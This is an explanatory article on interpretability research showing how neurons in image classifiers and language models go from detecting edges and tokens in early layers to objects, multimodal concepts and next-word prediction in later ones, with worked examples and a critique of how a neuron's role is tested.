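# How the function of neurons changes with depth in neural networks

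## Layers, neurons and how a neuron's role is tested

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Training adjusts the numbers inside each layer, and engineers don't decide what each layer should do. Researchers nonetheless tend to find that neurons near the input respond to simple, local features, such as an edge in an image or a particular word, while later neurons respond to combinations of what earlier ones computed. In language models, they also tend to find that the last layers mainly affect the choice of the next word. This pattern has exceptions, and researchers also have good evidence that many neighbouring layers do much the same work. Which description fits a given network depends partly on how researchers define and measure a neuron's function.

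### From one neuron to a stack of layers

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function $g$ to the sum:

$$n = g(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k + b)$$

The $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is a constant that training also sets, and $n$ is the neuron's activation. A common choice of $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is zero unless the inputs match the weights well enough. A layer is a set of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel. Its depth is its position between input and output, which researchers often give as a fraction of the total number of layers.

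First-layer neurons take the raw data as input. Second-layer neurons take the first layer's activations, so they can respond to combinations of first-layer features. Suppose one first-layer neuron gives 1 for a horizontal edge and another gives 1 for a vertical edge at the same spot. A second-layer neuron with weights 1 and 1 and $b = -1.5$ gets a sum of −0.5 for either edge alone, which $g$ turns into 0, and a sum of 0.5 for both together. It is a crude corner detector, although none of its weights applies directly to a pixel. Computing on the outputs of earlier neurons in this way is called composition. Without the nonlinearity $g$, extra layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not, because multiplying the input by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying it once by their product.

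Composition allows later neurons to do something new, but doesn't require it. A second layer could instead pass its inputs along with small corrections.

The expectation that neurons in deeper layers have new functions came from neuroscience. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, recording from the visual cortex of cats, began the work that distinguished "simple" from "complex" cells and suggested that simple cells send signals to complex ones. Kunihiko Fukushima used that arrangement in the neocognitron of 1979, a network whose successive layers combine local features into whole patterns. The neocognitron later inspired the convolutional network.

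### Two architectures

In a convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the previous layer. Copies of the neuron with identical weights cover every position in the image. The activations of neurons in deeper layers depend on larger regions of the image, so these neurons can detect objects by combining the outputs of neurons that detect parts.

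Language models use a different design, the transformer. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns each token a vector, its embedding. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream. Each layer changes it in two steps. Attention heads copy information from one token position to another, and then an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), the part that holds the neurons, works on each position separately. If $h^{(l)}$ is the residual stream on entering layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ the summed output of the attention heads and $m^{(l)}$ the output of the MLP, then

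$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, and that what one layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it. Each layer therefore has access to everything that came before, not only to the output of the previous layer. A neuron in layer 40 may respond to something that layer 39 computed, or it may respond mostly to the original token. A neuron's depth therefore gives the maximum number of steps that could contribute to its activation, and the actual number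 may be much smaller.

Each MLP neuron has two sets of weights. Its input weights define a direction in the residual stream, and the neuron becomes active when the stream points far enough that way. Its output weights define a second vector, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole MLP as a sum over its neurons:

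$$m = \sum_u n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

where $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ and $w^{\text{out}}_u$ its output vector. (Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which the activation is a product of two terms, but the output side works the same way.) The two sets of weights need not have anything to do with each other. A neuron can detect a French word and add a vector that favours a full stop. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose output vector points almost opposite to their input direction, and suggested that these delete from the stream the very thing they detect.

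### Features and crowded neurons

A feature is a property the network represents, either of the input or of the output it is preparing, such as the text being in French. Ferrando and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition. The usual working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The simplest case would be one neuron per feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

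A leading explanation is superposition: a network may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. When a network had to store five features in two dimensions and the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, networks of this kind stored more of them, with some interference, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, stresses. It would produce polysemantic neurons, but these could have other causes.

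Single neurons are often hard to describe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an attempt to explain the neurons of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by what activates them. The explanations closely matched the real activations for more than 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority. Many researchers have therefore moved to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

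The move away from neurons may have been too hasty. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that would reproduce how Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons were enough to do so almost perfectly, which is close to the number of autoencoder features needed. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the individual coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which required roughly a hundred times as many units as the activations inside the MLP. Neurons therefore remain reasonable to study, even if few of them fit a one-line description.

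### Three tests of a role

From here on, a unit's role means three things, each tested in a different way: what it responds to, what it passes to later layers, and what fails when it is removed.

**The activation test** identifies what makes a unit active. Researchers run the network on a large collection of inputs, pick out those that activate the unit most and describe what they share. The test takes few resources, but it doesn't show what the unit then does. It may also grow less reliable with depth. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a method that summarises the token sequences on which each neuron activates, in models with an activation function meant to yield cleaner neurons. The summaries were accurate in early layers and got gradually worse in later ones. A late neuron that seems to have no clear trigger may therefore have one that the method missed.

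**The output test** examines what a unit writes. In a transformer, everything a unit adds to the residual stream eventually passes through the unembedding, so a shortcut is to multiply a neuron's output vector by the unembedding to see which tokens' scores it raises or lowers. The logit lens does the same with the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer. It applies the unembedding as if that layer were the last and shows which next token would score highest.

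This shortcut captures only a unit's direct effect on the output and misses its indirect effect through later layers. An early neuron whose output is used only by a neuron ten layers later can look meaningless through the lens. The lens also assumes that intermediate layers represent information in the same format as the last layer. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

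**The removal test**, generally called ablation, shows what goes wrong without the neuron. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likens it to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the deficits that follow damage. Because a neuron's activation must have some value, the experimenter has to replace it with zero, the neuron's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input.

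The choice of replacement value can decide the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capital cities with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing, so the selected neurons passed the usual test. But giving them the values they took on other capital questions hardly changed the margin, because their activations were nearly the same whatever the question. The model relied on a constant signal from these neurons, and nothing suggested that they held information about any particular capital.

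Patching is a more specific form of the same intervention. The experimenter records an activation on a second input and inserts it into the run on the first, to see whether the answer changes as expected from the second input. Yavuz asked the larger Qwen3-1.7B who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and the model answered "Scar". When Yavuz patched in the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", it answered "Simba". Patching made the answer begin with the intermediate name in nine of 11 such two-step questions, while patching random neurons never changed which answer the model preferred.

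Even a clean result like this doesn't show that the computation happens only in those 12 neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, the full group changed the preferred answer for ten questions, and for seven of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. A removal test can also miss a unit that normally matters, because later layers can make up for the loss.

### One feature, conflicting answers

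Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give an example of the tests disagreeing about a feature that a sparse autoencoder found in layer 8 of Google's Gemma 2. The feature is active on the word "primary", and applying the logit lens to the vector it writes also gives "primary" in various spellings. But amplifying the feature far enough makes the model write "school school school", rather than "primary" as the first two tests would suggest.

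The likely explanation is that the feature marks the *current* word as "primary", and later layers then predict what usually follows. For a feature in layer 22, by contrast, the logit lens gave "hair", and amplifying the feature did produce sentences about hair, although other words activated it. Arad and colleagues amplified a feature, whereas the removal test takes it away, but in both cases what a unit appears to write can differ from what it causes.

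Disagreements of this kind are common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared what activates a feature with what it promotes for 215 features of the smaller Gemma-2-2B, and judged the two to differ in meaning for 70.7% of them. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". The exact share deserves little weight because it depends on how finely one divides meanings. They counted a difference for a feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "statutes", but not for one that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar". Still, anyone who claims that function changes with depth has to say which test they used. Finding that early neurons respond to words and late neurons promote words doesn't by itself show a change, because the two findings come from different tests.

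### What "qualitatively different" should mean

Two layers do qualitatively different things if their units respond to a different kind of input or have a different kind of effect. A difference in weights is not enough, since no two neurons in a network have identical weights. An edge detector and a dog-head detector are qualitatively different, but detectors for edges at 30 and at 45 degrees are not. Similarly, if one layer of a language model raises the probability of "Paris" from 40% to 60% and the next raises it from 60% to 75%, the second layer is only repeating the first layer's operation or making its result more precise.

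If the units of two layers gave the same kinds of results on all three tests, there would be little evidence of a qualitative difference between the layers. A more direct check is to swap the two layers, or to run one of them twice in place of the other. If the output barely changes, neither layer can depend much on the other running first, which is evidence against the idea that the later layer builds something new from what the earlier one computed.

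## From edges to objects in the image classifier InceptionV1

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a convolutional network from 2014. It learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, and its only task was to pick the right label. About a hundred of the labels are dog breeds, which is why dogs come up so often below.

That task includes no instruction to detect edges, curves or wheels. To find out what the neurons do detect, a group based mainly at OpenAI examined them one at a time, along with the weights that connect them. The group published its results in 2020 and 2021 as the "Circuits" series in the online journal *Distill*. The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), proposed that most neurons have an understandable role and that the weights between them form readable algorithms, which it called circuits.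 It described these claims as speculative, and the evidence is much better for some neurons than for others.

### What the neurons detect at each depth

The first five layers contain 1,056 neurons, counting a neuron's copies across the image as one. The group sorted these neurons into families by hand. The layers called "mixed" run filters of several sizes side by side.

| Layer | What typical neurons respond to |
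|---|---|
| conv2d0 (the first) | Edges at one angle; contrasts between two colours |
| conv2d1 | Edges at one angle, whichever side is darker |
| conv2d2 | Longer lines (about a quarter of the neurons), tiny curves, corners, simple textures |
| mixed3a | Early curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | Full curves, boundaries of objects, fur, eyes, very small heads |
| mixed4a | Spirals and solid shapes, such as the top of a cup seen at an angle |
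| Later mixed4 layers | Dog heads, parts of cars, whole cars |

Some of these steps are simple enough to follow in the weights. An edge detector in conv2d0 may respond only when the left side of the edge is darker. A neuron in conv2d1 has positive weights from that detector and from its mirror image, so it responds whichever side is darker. Simple and complex cells in the visual cortex differ in much the same way. In mixed3a, some neurons respond to the absence of colour. Almost all their large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so any strong colour switches them off.

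*Zoom In* and a later article in the series, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), describe a less predictable type of neuron, which responds to fine detail on one side of its patch of the image and smooth texture on the other. This pattern often marks the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background, and boundary detectors in mixed3b use it together with changes in colour.

The neurons are grouped into families partly for convenience. Many neurons in mixed3b don't fit well into any family, including some that respond to certain animal body parts but also to many other things.

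### Seven checks on the curve detectors

It is easy to look at a neuron's favourite images and see what one expects to see. Olah and colleagues therefore picked one family for closer study. These neurons, in mixed3b, respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. The group checked that description in seven ways:

1. They adjusted an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation, and the result was reliably a curve.
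2. They looked at ImageNet photographs that activated the neuron to different degrees. The strongest activations came from curves at the expected angle, and moderate ones from flatter or tilted curves.
3. They drew artificial curves with many angles, curvatures and backgrounds. The neurons responded near the expected angle, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
4. They rotated photographs that activated one neuron. Its activation faded, and the neuron for the next angle took over.
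5. They read the weights coming into the neurons and found a recognisable method of detecting curves.
6. They looked at which later neurons use the curve detectors, and found detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces.
7. They set all the weights by hand to follow the method from the fifth check, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

The first four are all versions of the activation test. Only the second depends on which things happen to appear together in photographs, so it would be weak evidence on its own. Many of the images that most strongly activate one of these neurons show clocks, for example, so the neuron could be a clock detector. The artificial curves rule this out because they activate the neuron without containing a clock.

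The fifth check shows how the network builds full curve detectors from earlier neurons. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each full curve detector in the next layer. If the two prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore becomes active when several short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. If the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along that curve are negative.

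The seventh check is the most demanding, because neurons built from a wrong account of the method would probably behave differently from the trained ones. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared hand-built and trained neurons on artificial curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations.

None of the seven checks removes the neurons, so the checks don't show how much the classifier depends on them. The name "curve detector" also describes strong activations better than weak ones. One of these neurons is active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand and found no clear curve in many of those that activated it more weakly. When the images are weighted by how strongly they activate the neuron, those with clear or imperfect curves make up about 55% of the total. Some of the rest contained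 faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

Olah and colleagues saw similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. This suggests that the detectors aren't an accident of InceptionV1, though the researchers called the evidence anecdotal.

### A car from windows, body and wheels

Curves are only slightly more complex than edges. Researchers disagreed more about whether later neurons detect objects, because some believed that image classifiers rely mainly on texture. A neuron that is most active on photographs of cars, for example, might be responding to shiny paint or asphalt.

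One neuron in mixed4c responds to cars. Its largest inputs come from neurons in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels, and the weights depend on position. Window detectors increase the neuron's activation when they respond in the upper part of its patch, and wheel detectors do so in the lower part.

A simplified version with invented weights shows why the layout matters. Let $W$, $H$ and $B$ be the activations of a window, a wheel and a car-body detector, each either 0 or 1, and let

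$$n = g(W_{\text{top}} - W_{\text{bottom}} + H_{\text{bottom}} - H_{\text{top}} + B - 2)$$

For an ordinary car the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, and the neuron is active. For an upside-down car the sum is −1 − 1 + 1 − 2 = −3, which $g$ turns into 0, although every part is still there. A house with windows in the upper half gives −1, and so does a bicycle. The information "car" comes from the combination of inputs, including how the parts are arranged, rather than from any single input.

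The weights are better evidence of composition than a list of the images that activate the neuron most. Such a list shows that cars and high activations occur together, which could have many causes. The network multiplies the earlier activations by the weights, so if the wheel detector becomes more active at the bottom of the patch and nothing else changes, the sum for the car neuron has to rise. Researchers can also use this account to predict what happens in untested cases, such as upside-down cars or a network in which someone has edited the weights. Olah and colleagues argued that such predictions make claims about circuits falsifiable.

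They did not report such an edit for the car neuron, so their explanation of it depends on reading the weights correctly. That requires the labels of the input neurons to be right, because if the "wheel" detector also responds to something unrelated, the car neuron may too. The published weight diagrams are also slightly simplified, since they often show the product of two successive sets of weights and leave out the nonlinearity between them.

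### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

The dog-head circuit is longer and combines features differently. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The two pathways have negative weights to each other, so evidence for one direction suppresses the other. Later neurons have positive weights from both pathways and respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases".

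The network could have reached a similar result more crudely, with a neuron that responds to any jumble of fur, eyes and snout. The photographs that activate such a neuron most strongly might look the same, but examining the weights distinguishes the two possibilities. For example, neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. However, Olah and colleagues also found more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways, so those pathways don't fully describe the circuit.

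Both circuits are evidence that the later layers do more than repeat the earlier ones. The car neuron responds to an arrangement that none of its inputs detects, and the last dog neurons no longer encode a difference that the neurons before them preserve.

### Cars stored among the dogs

One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds cleanly to cars, but the next layer doesn't. Instead, the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, which causes little confusion here because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

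The network separates cars from dogs and then mixes them again in later neurons, so a failure to separate them does not explain why those neurons respond to both.

This limits what anyone can learn by studying a network neuron by neuron. Someone surveying that next layer would find dog detectors with some odd secondary responses and might conclude that the layer has nothing to do with cars. The weights would also be harder to interpret. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, one weight has to represent 25 possible relationships. In mixed4e, one neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and artificial images made to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal rather than a property that all three share.

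In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's activations down into features, to the same first five layers. The curve neurons in mixed3b miss some orientations, and the autoencoders found curve features for several of these. The features were already present, spread across neurons that seemed to do something else.

Gorton also decomposed a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves at two very different angles. It split mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Under stronger pressure towards sparse activations, the third feature shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the third was a failure of the autoencoder rather than something the network represents. Gorton presented the work as an early report built on examples. It supports the general idea of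 superposition but doesn't test the most striking case, neurons shared by cars and dogs, because it stops at mixed3b, well before the layers where those neurons occur.

### Measurements of whole layers

Studying selected circuits closely can't establish how typical they are. Earlier researchers had studied the effects of depth more broadly, mostly in AlexNet and closely related networks. AlexNet is the eight-layer network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

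Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, randomly selected neurons from each layer and found the nine images that activated each one most strongly. They then ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, from a single activation back to the pixels, to reconstruct the parts of the image that had caused it. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in a variety of poses. The nine images for one layer-5 neuron seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstruction showed that the neuron was responding to the grass behind the objects.

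Two of their other results don't depend on anyone naming what a neuron detects. Shifting, rotating or rescaling an image slightly changed the activations dramatically in the first layer and much less near the output. The early layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while the later ones took 40 to 50.

Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of images with a grey square and found early evidence that the parts that activate neurons most strongly aren't always the most important for classification. In one picture of a car, the lettering on the vehicle produced the strongest layer-5 activity, but covering the wheel disrupted the classification more.

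**Counting concepts.** Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human eye with a score. They assembled images in which people had marked colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, 1,197 concepts in all. For each neuron $k$ they marked the regions $M_k$ where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with the regions $L_c$ that people had marked as concept $c$:

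$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The score is the area the two share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, over the whole set of images. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its score was above 0.04. This threshold is generous, but they found that changing it had little effect on how the networks compared. In versions of AlexNet trained on objects and on scenes, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth.

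The results depend on the list of concepts used to label neurons. Human raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of the interpretable neurons in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first, where the available colour and texture words often didn't fit. Labels can also make a layer look more advanced than it is. In InceptionV1's mixed3b, the best-matching label for one neuron is "cat", but the neuron seems to detect whiskers pointing left.

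Another test by Bau and colleagues bears on whether single neurons are worth studying. They replaced the 256 neurons of the fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. If concepts were spread evenly over all possible combinations of neurons, the mixtures should have matched about as many as the original neurons did. A network sometimes spreads a feature over many neurons, as with the car signal, but individual neurons in this layer matched human concepts far more often than random mixtures did.

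**Transplanting layers.** In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested how general each layer's features are without labelling what the neurons detect. They split ImageNet's classes at random into two sets of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first $n$ layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify the other set. If the copied layers detect things useful for any image, the new network should do as well as one trained only on that set.

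With one or two copied layers, the network did almost exactly as well. With three it did slightly worse, and with four to seven the loss was larger. When the two sets were as different as possible, with man-made things in one and natural things in the other, the loss by the last copied layer was 25%, compared with 8% for the random split. The later layers had become more specific to their original task.

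A control experiment revealed a second reason for the loss, besides specialisation. Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network, froze them, and trained new layers on top for the *same* 500 classes. Performance still fell when they cut the network in the middle, especially after the fourth or fifth layer. The new upper layers failed to learn to use the frozen ones as well as the original upper layers had when the whole network trained together. This effect explained most of the loss at layers three to five, while specialisation explained most of it at layers six and seven. This result fits composition rather well, because it suggests that neurons in the middle layers depend closely on particular neurons in adjacent layers.

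### A photograph, a drawing and a written name

Researchers have probably followed this progression further in CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, than in any other convolutional network. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained together to match pictures from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined the last layers of the image network.

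One neuron in the model CLIP responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with a neuron for human faces in InceptionV1, which responds to photographs but hardly at all to drawings or text. The closest parallel is a neuron in the human brain, reported in a 2005 study, that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

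These neurons don't respond exclusively to one person or thing. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to Mike Pence. But when Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images by hand, more than 90% of those with the highest activations were related to Trump. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, they judged 76% to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they couldn't explain the remaining 6%.

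Because some neurons in CLIP respond to both pictures and words, text added to an image can change how the model classifies it. Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI described a similar trick with a finance neuron, which responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. Dollar signs on a picture of a dog could make the model classify the dog as a piggy bank.

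Depth alone doesn't explain such neurons. Captions mention people, places and moods, which ImageNet's labels mostly don't, so training on captions makes the image network more likely to represent them. Some neurons in CLIP's last layers still respond to spelling rather than abstract concepts, including one for words ending in "-ing". Some knowledge also has no neuron of its own. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one.

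Something similar can occur in language models without joint training on images. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes neurons in GPT-J that respond to features of an image and promote related words, after a separate network converts the image into input the model can use. One of these neurons, in layer 14, responds to horses.

### Depth in vision transformers

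A first-layer neuron in InceptionV1 could never detect a car, because its patch of the image is only a few pixels wide. Some progress from small patterns to large ones is therefore built into the design. This is less true of transformers, which many newer image models are. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats each as a token, so its attention heads can combine distant parts of the image from the first layer on. Any progression from local to global patterns in such a model must therefore be learned.

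In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured how much each MLP's output draws on earlier layers in two 12-layer transformer versions of CLIP's image network. To do this, they trained cross-layer transcoders, sparse substitutes for the MLPs. Each transcoder feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and any later layer.

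For the image patches, most of the output at each layer came from features at that same layer, with a little from neighbouring layers. The first layer still contributed something at every depth. But the output of the extra token that summarises the whole image drew on many depths, and several early layers contributed at least as much as the last layer.

To see whether these contributions matter, Chatzoudis and colleagues rebuilt the output of the last MLP without some of them. On 100 ImageNet classes, leaving out the largest contribution cut accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four largest left accuracy unchanged. The pattern was less clear on two other image sets. Leaving out the largest contribution reduced performance by only 0.3 percentage points on COCO, and keeping only the four largest reduced it by more than a point on CIFAR-100.

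The 12 layers don't process the patches independently. A feature at layer 8 takes its input from the residual stream, which already contains the output of layers 1 to 7, so the credit given to layer 8 may include much of what earlier layers computed. The substitutes are also imperfect for patches, since using them for every token in every layer lowered accuracy on the ImageNet classes from 80.4% to 68.9%. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that the first layer keeps contributing edges and textures, but their scores compare layers and don't identify what the features respond to.

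## Early and late neurons in GPT-2 and similar language models

An image classifier starts from pixels, so its first neurons can detect little beyond edges and colours. A language model starts from tokens, many of which are whole words, so it is less obvious what its early neurons could add. They are useful partly because tokens often don't match units of meaning. The software that splits text into tokens relies on statistics rather than meaning, so it may cut a word into fragments that mean nothing alone, and it treats "social security" as two tokens although the phrase means something that neither word does.

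Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, described early neurons that seem to recover words from tokens, a process they called detokenization. One responds to "ing" when the previous token is "Trend", so in effect it detects the word "Trending". Three others respond to the token "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans text, but not to the English word. In the last layer, they found neurons that do roughly the reverse. For example, one responds to "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model write "stragglers" one piece at a time. Neurons in the middle layers were more abstract, such as one that responds to numbers only when they are counts of people.

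The group described this layout as very preliminary, and the evidence for it was fairly weak. The examples were hand-picked, and the models had an unusual activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret. The group has also become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, the method it used to measure how many were interpretable. Later researchers have tested parts of the layout in ordinary models with better methods. Vedang Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of processing, starting with detokenization.

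### Phrases, tokens and positions

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched EleutherAI's Pythia language models for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each term, they found many neurons that separated it almost perfectly from other word pairs containing one of its words.

On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated strings. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors", but 16 of its 20 strongest activations in a very large collection of text were on a fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 examples would probably have concluded that the neuron detects German.

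The network can still recognise a phrase by combining such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that each respond to "social security" and to many other strings. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. This is an example of superposition in a real language model. Superposition suits n-grams (sequences of *n* tokens) because only one n-gram of a given length can end at any position, so the network never has to represent two of the same length at once.

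*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied Meta's OPT models, whose activation function gives exactly zero for any negative input, so each neuron is clearly on or off. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of neurons never switched on in over 20 million tokens of varied text. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network. Some may be so specific that the patterns they respond to did not appear in the sample.

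Many of the remaining neurons in the first half respond to one word. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if it switched on at least 95% of the time when one of up to five tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Most detect variants of a single word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. The researchers suggest that common words are few enough for some to have their own neurons in early layers, whereas later layers represent far more concepts than they have neurons.

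More than 80% of these token detectors have output weights that push the residual stream away from the tokens they detect. The "weather" neuron, for example, lowers the score of "weather" itself, while raising the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow the word. The stream at each position starts as a representation of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one, and these neurons seem to remove some of the information that is no longer needed.

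Other OPT neurons respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons respond to different positions and together cover them all. These patterns depend partly on the model's design. For example, the 350-million-parameter OPT model, which applies normalisation at a different point in each layer, has no dead neurons.

### How a model joins two fragments

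A neuron can detect "Trending" at the position of "ing" only after an attention head has moved information about "Trend" there. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced this process in Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta.

Busigin and Pinter split words that the model normally receives as one token. If the model recovers the word, the residual stream at the last fragment should end up close to the stream for the intact word. They measured this closeness near the end of the network by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The split "po" + "or" scored 0.91, but "err" + "or" scored only 0.48. When the score was low, the model's predictions were bad. After "advance" + "d", for example, it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had started a new word.

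"Poor" and "error" end in the same fragment when split this way, so any difference between the two runs at that fragment must have come through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output of the second layer (layer 1, counting from 0) from the run on "poor" into the run on "error". Across 6,409 such pairs, the patch closed 53% of the gap between the unpatched run and a successful reconstruction of the other word. On a measure that also works for ordinary phrases, it closed 51% of the gap for split words but only 6% for pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

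They also tested pairs with the same first fragment, such as "fo" + "lder", which the model reconstructs well, and "fo" + "od", which it doesn't. Patching the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of the layer-1 MLP closed 53%. This suggests that attention carries information about the earlier fragment and the MLP combines it with the local one.

The signal from attention is weak. Three heads carry most of it, and the vectors they output point only slightly towards the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output up from zero to its normal size, the reconstruction improved smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They take this as evidence against the idea that the MLP simply retrieves a stored entry for the whole word.

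The same two steps appeared in all twelve models Busigin and Pinter tested, from eight families, mostly within the first 6–30% of the layers. The depth varied with how a model encodes position. In the six models whose attention scores depend directly on the distance between tokens, patching the residual stream closed 80% of the gap by layers 1 to 3. The five models that learn a separate vector for each position reached 80% at layers 5 to 10, and BLOOM, which uses another method, reached it at layer 5. Busigin and Pinter suggest that models with learned position vectors first have to compute which tokens are adjacent, but they haven't tested this.

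GPT-2 is one of the slower families to combine word fragments. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, using only GPT-2's weights, that some first-layer attention heads favour fragments that belong together, such as "Liber" and "tarian". Other terms in the same calculation favour nearby tokens. GPT-2 can therefore start matching fragments in its first layer, but in the Large and XL versions, patching the residual stream after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, and the figure did not reach 80% until layer 7.

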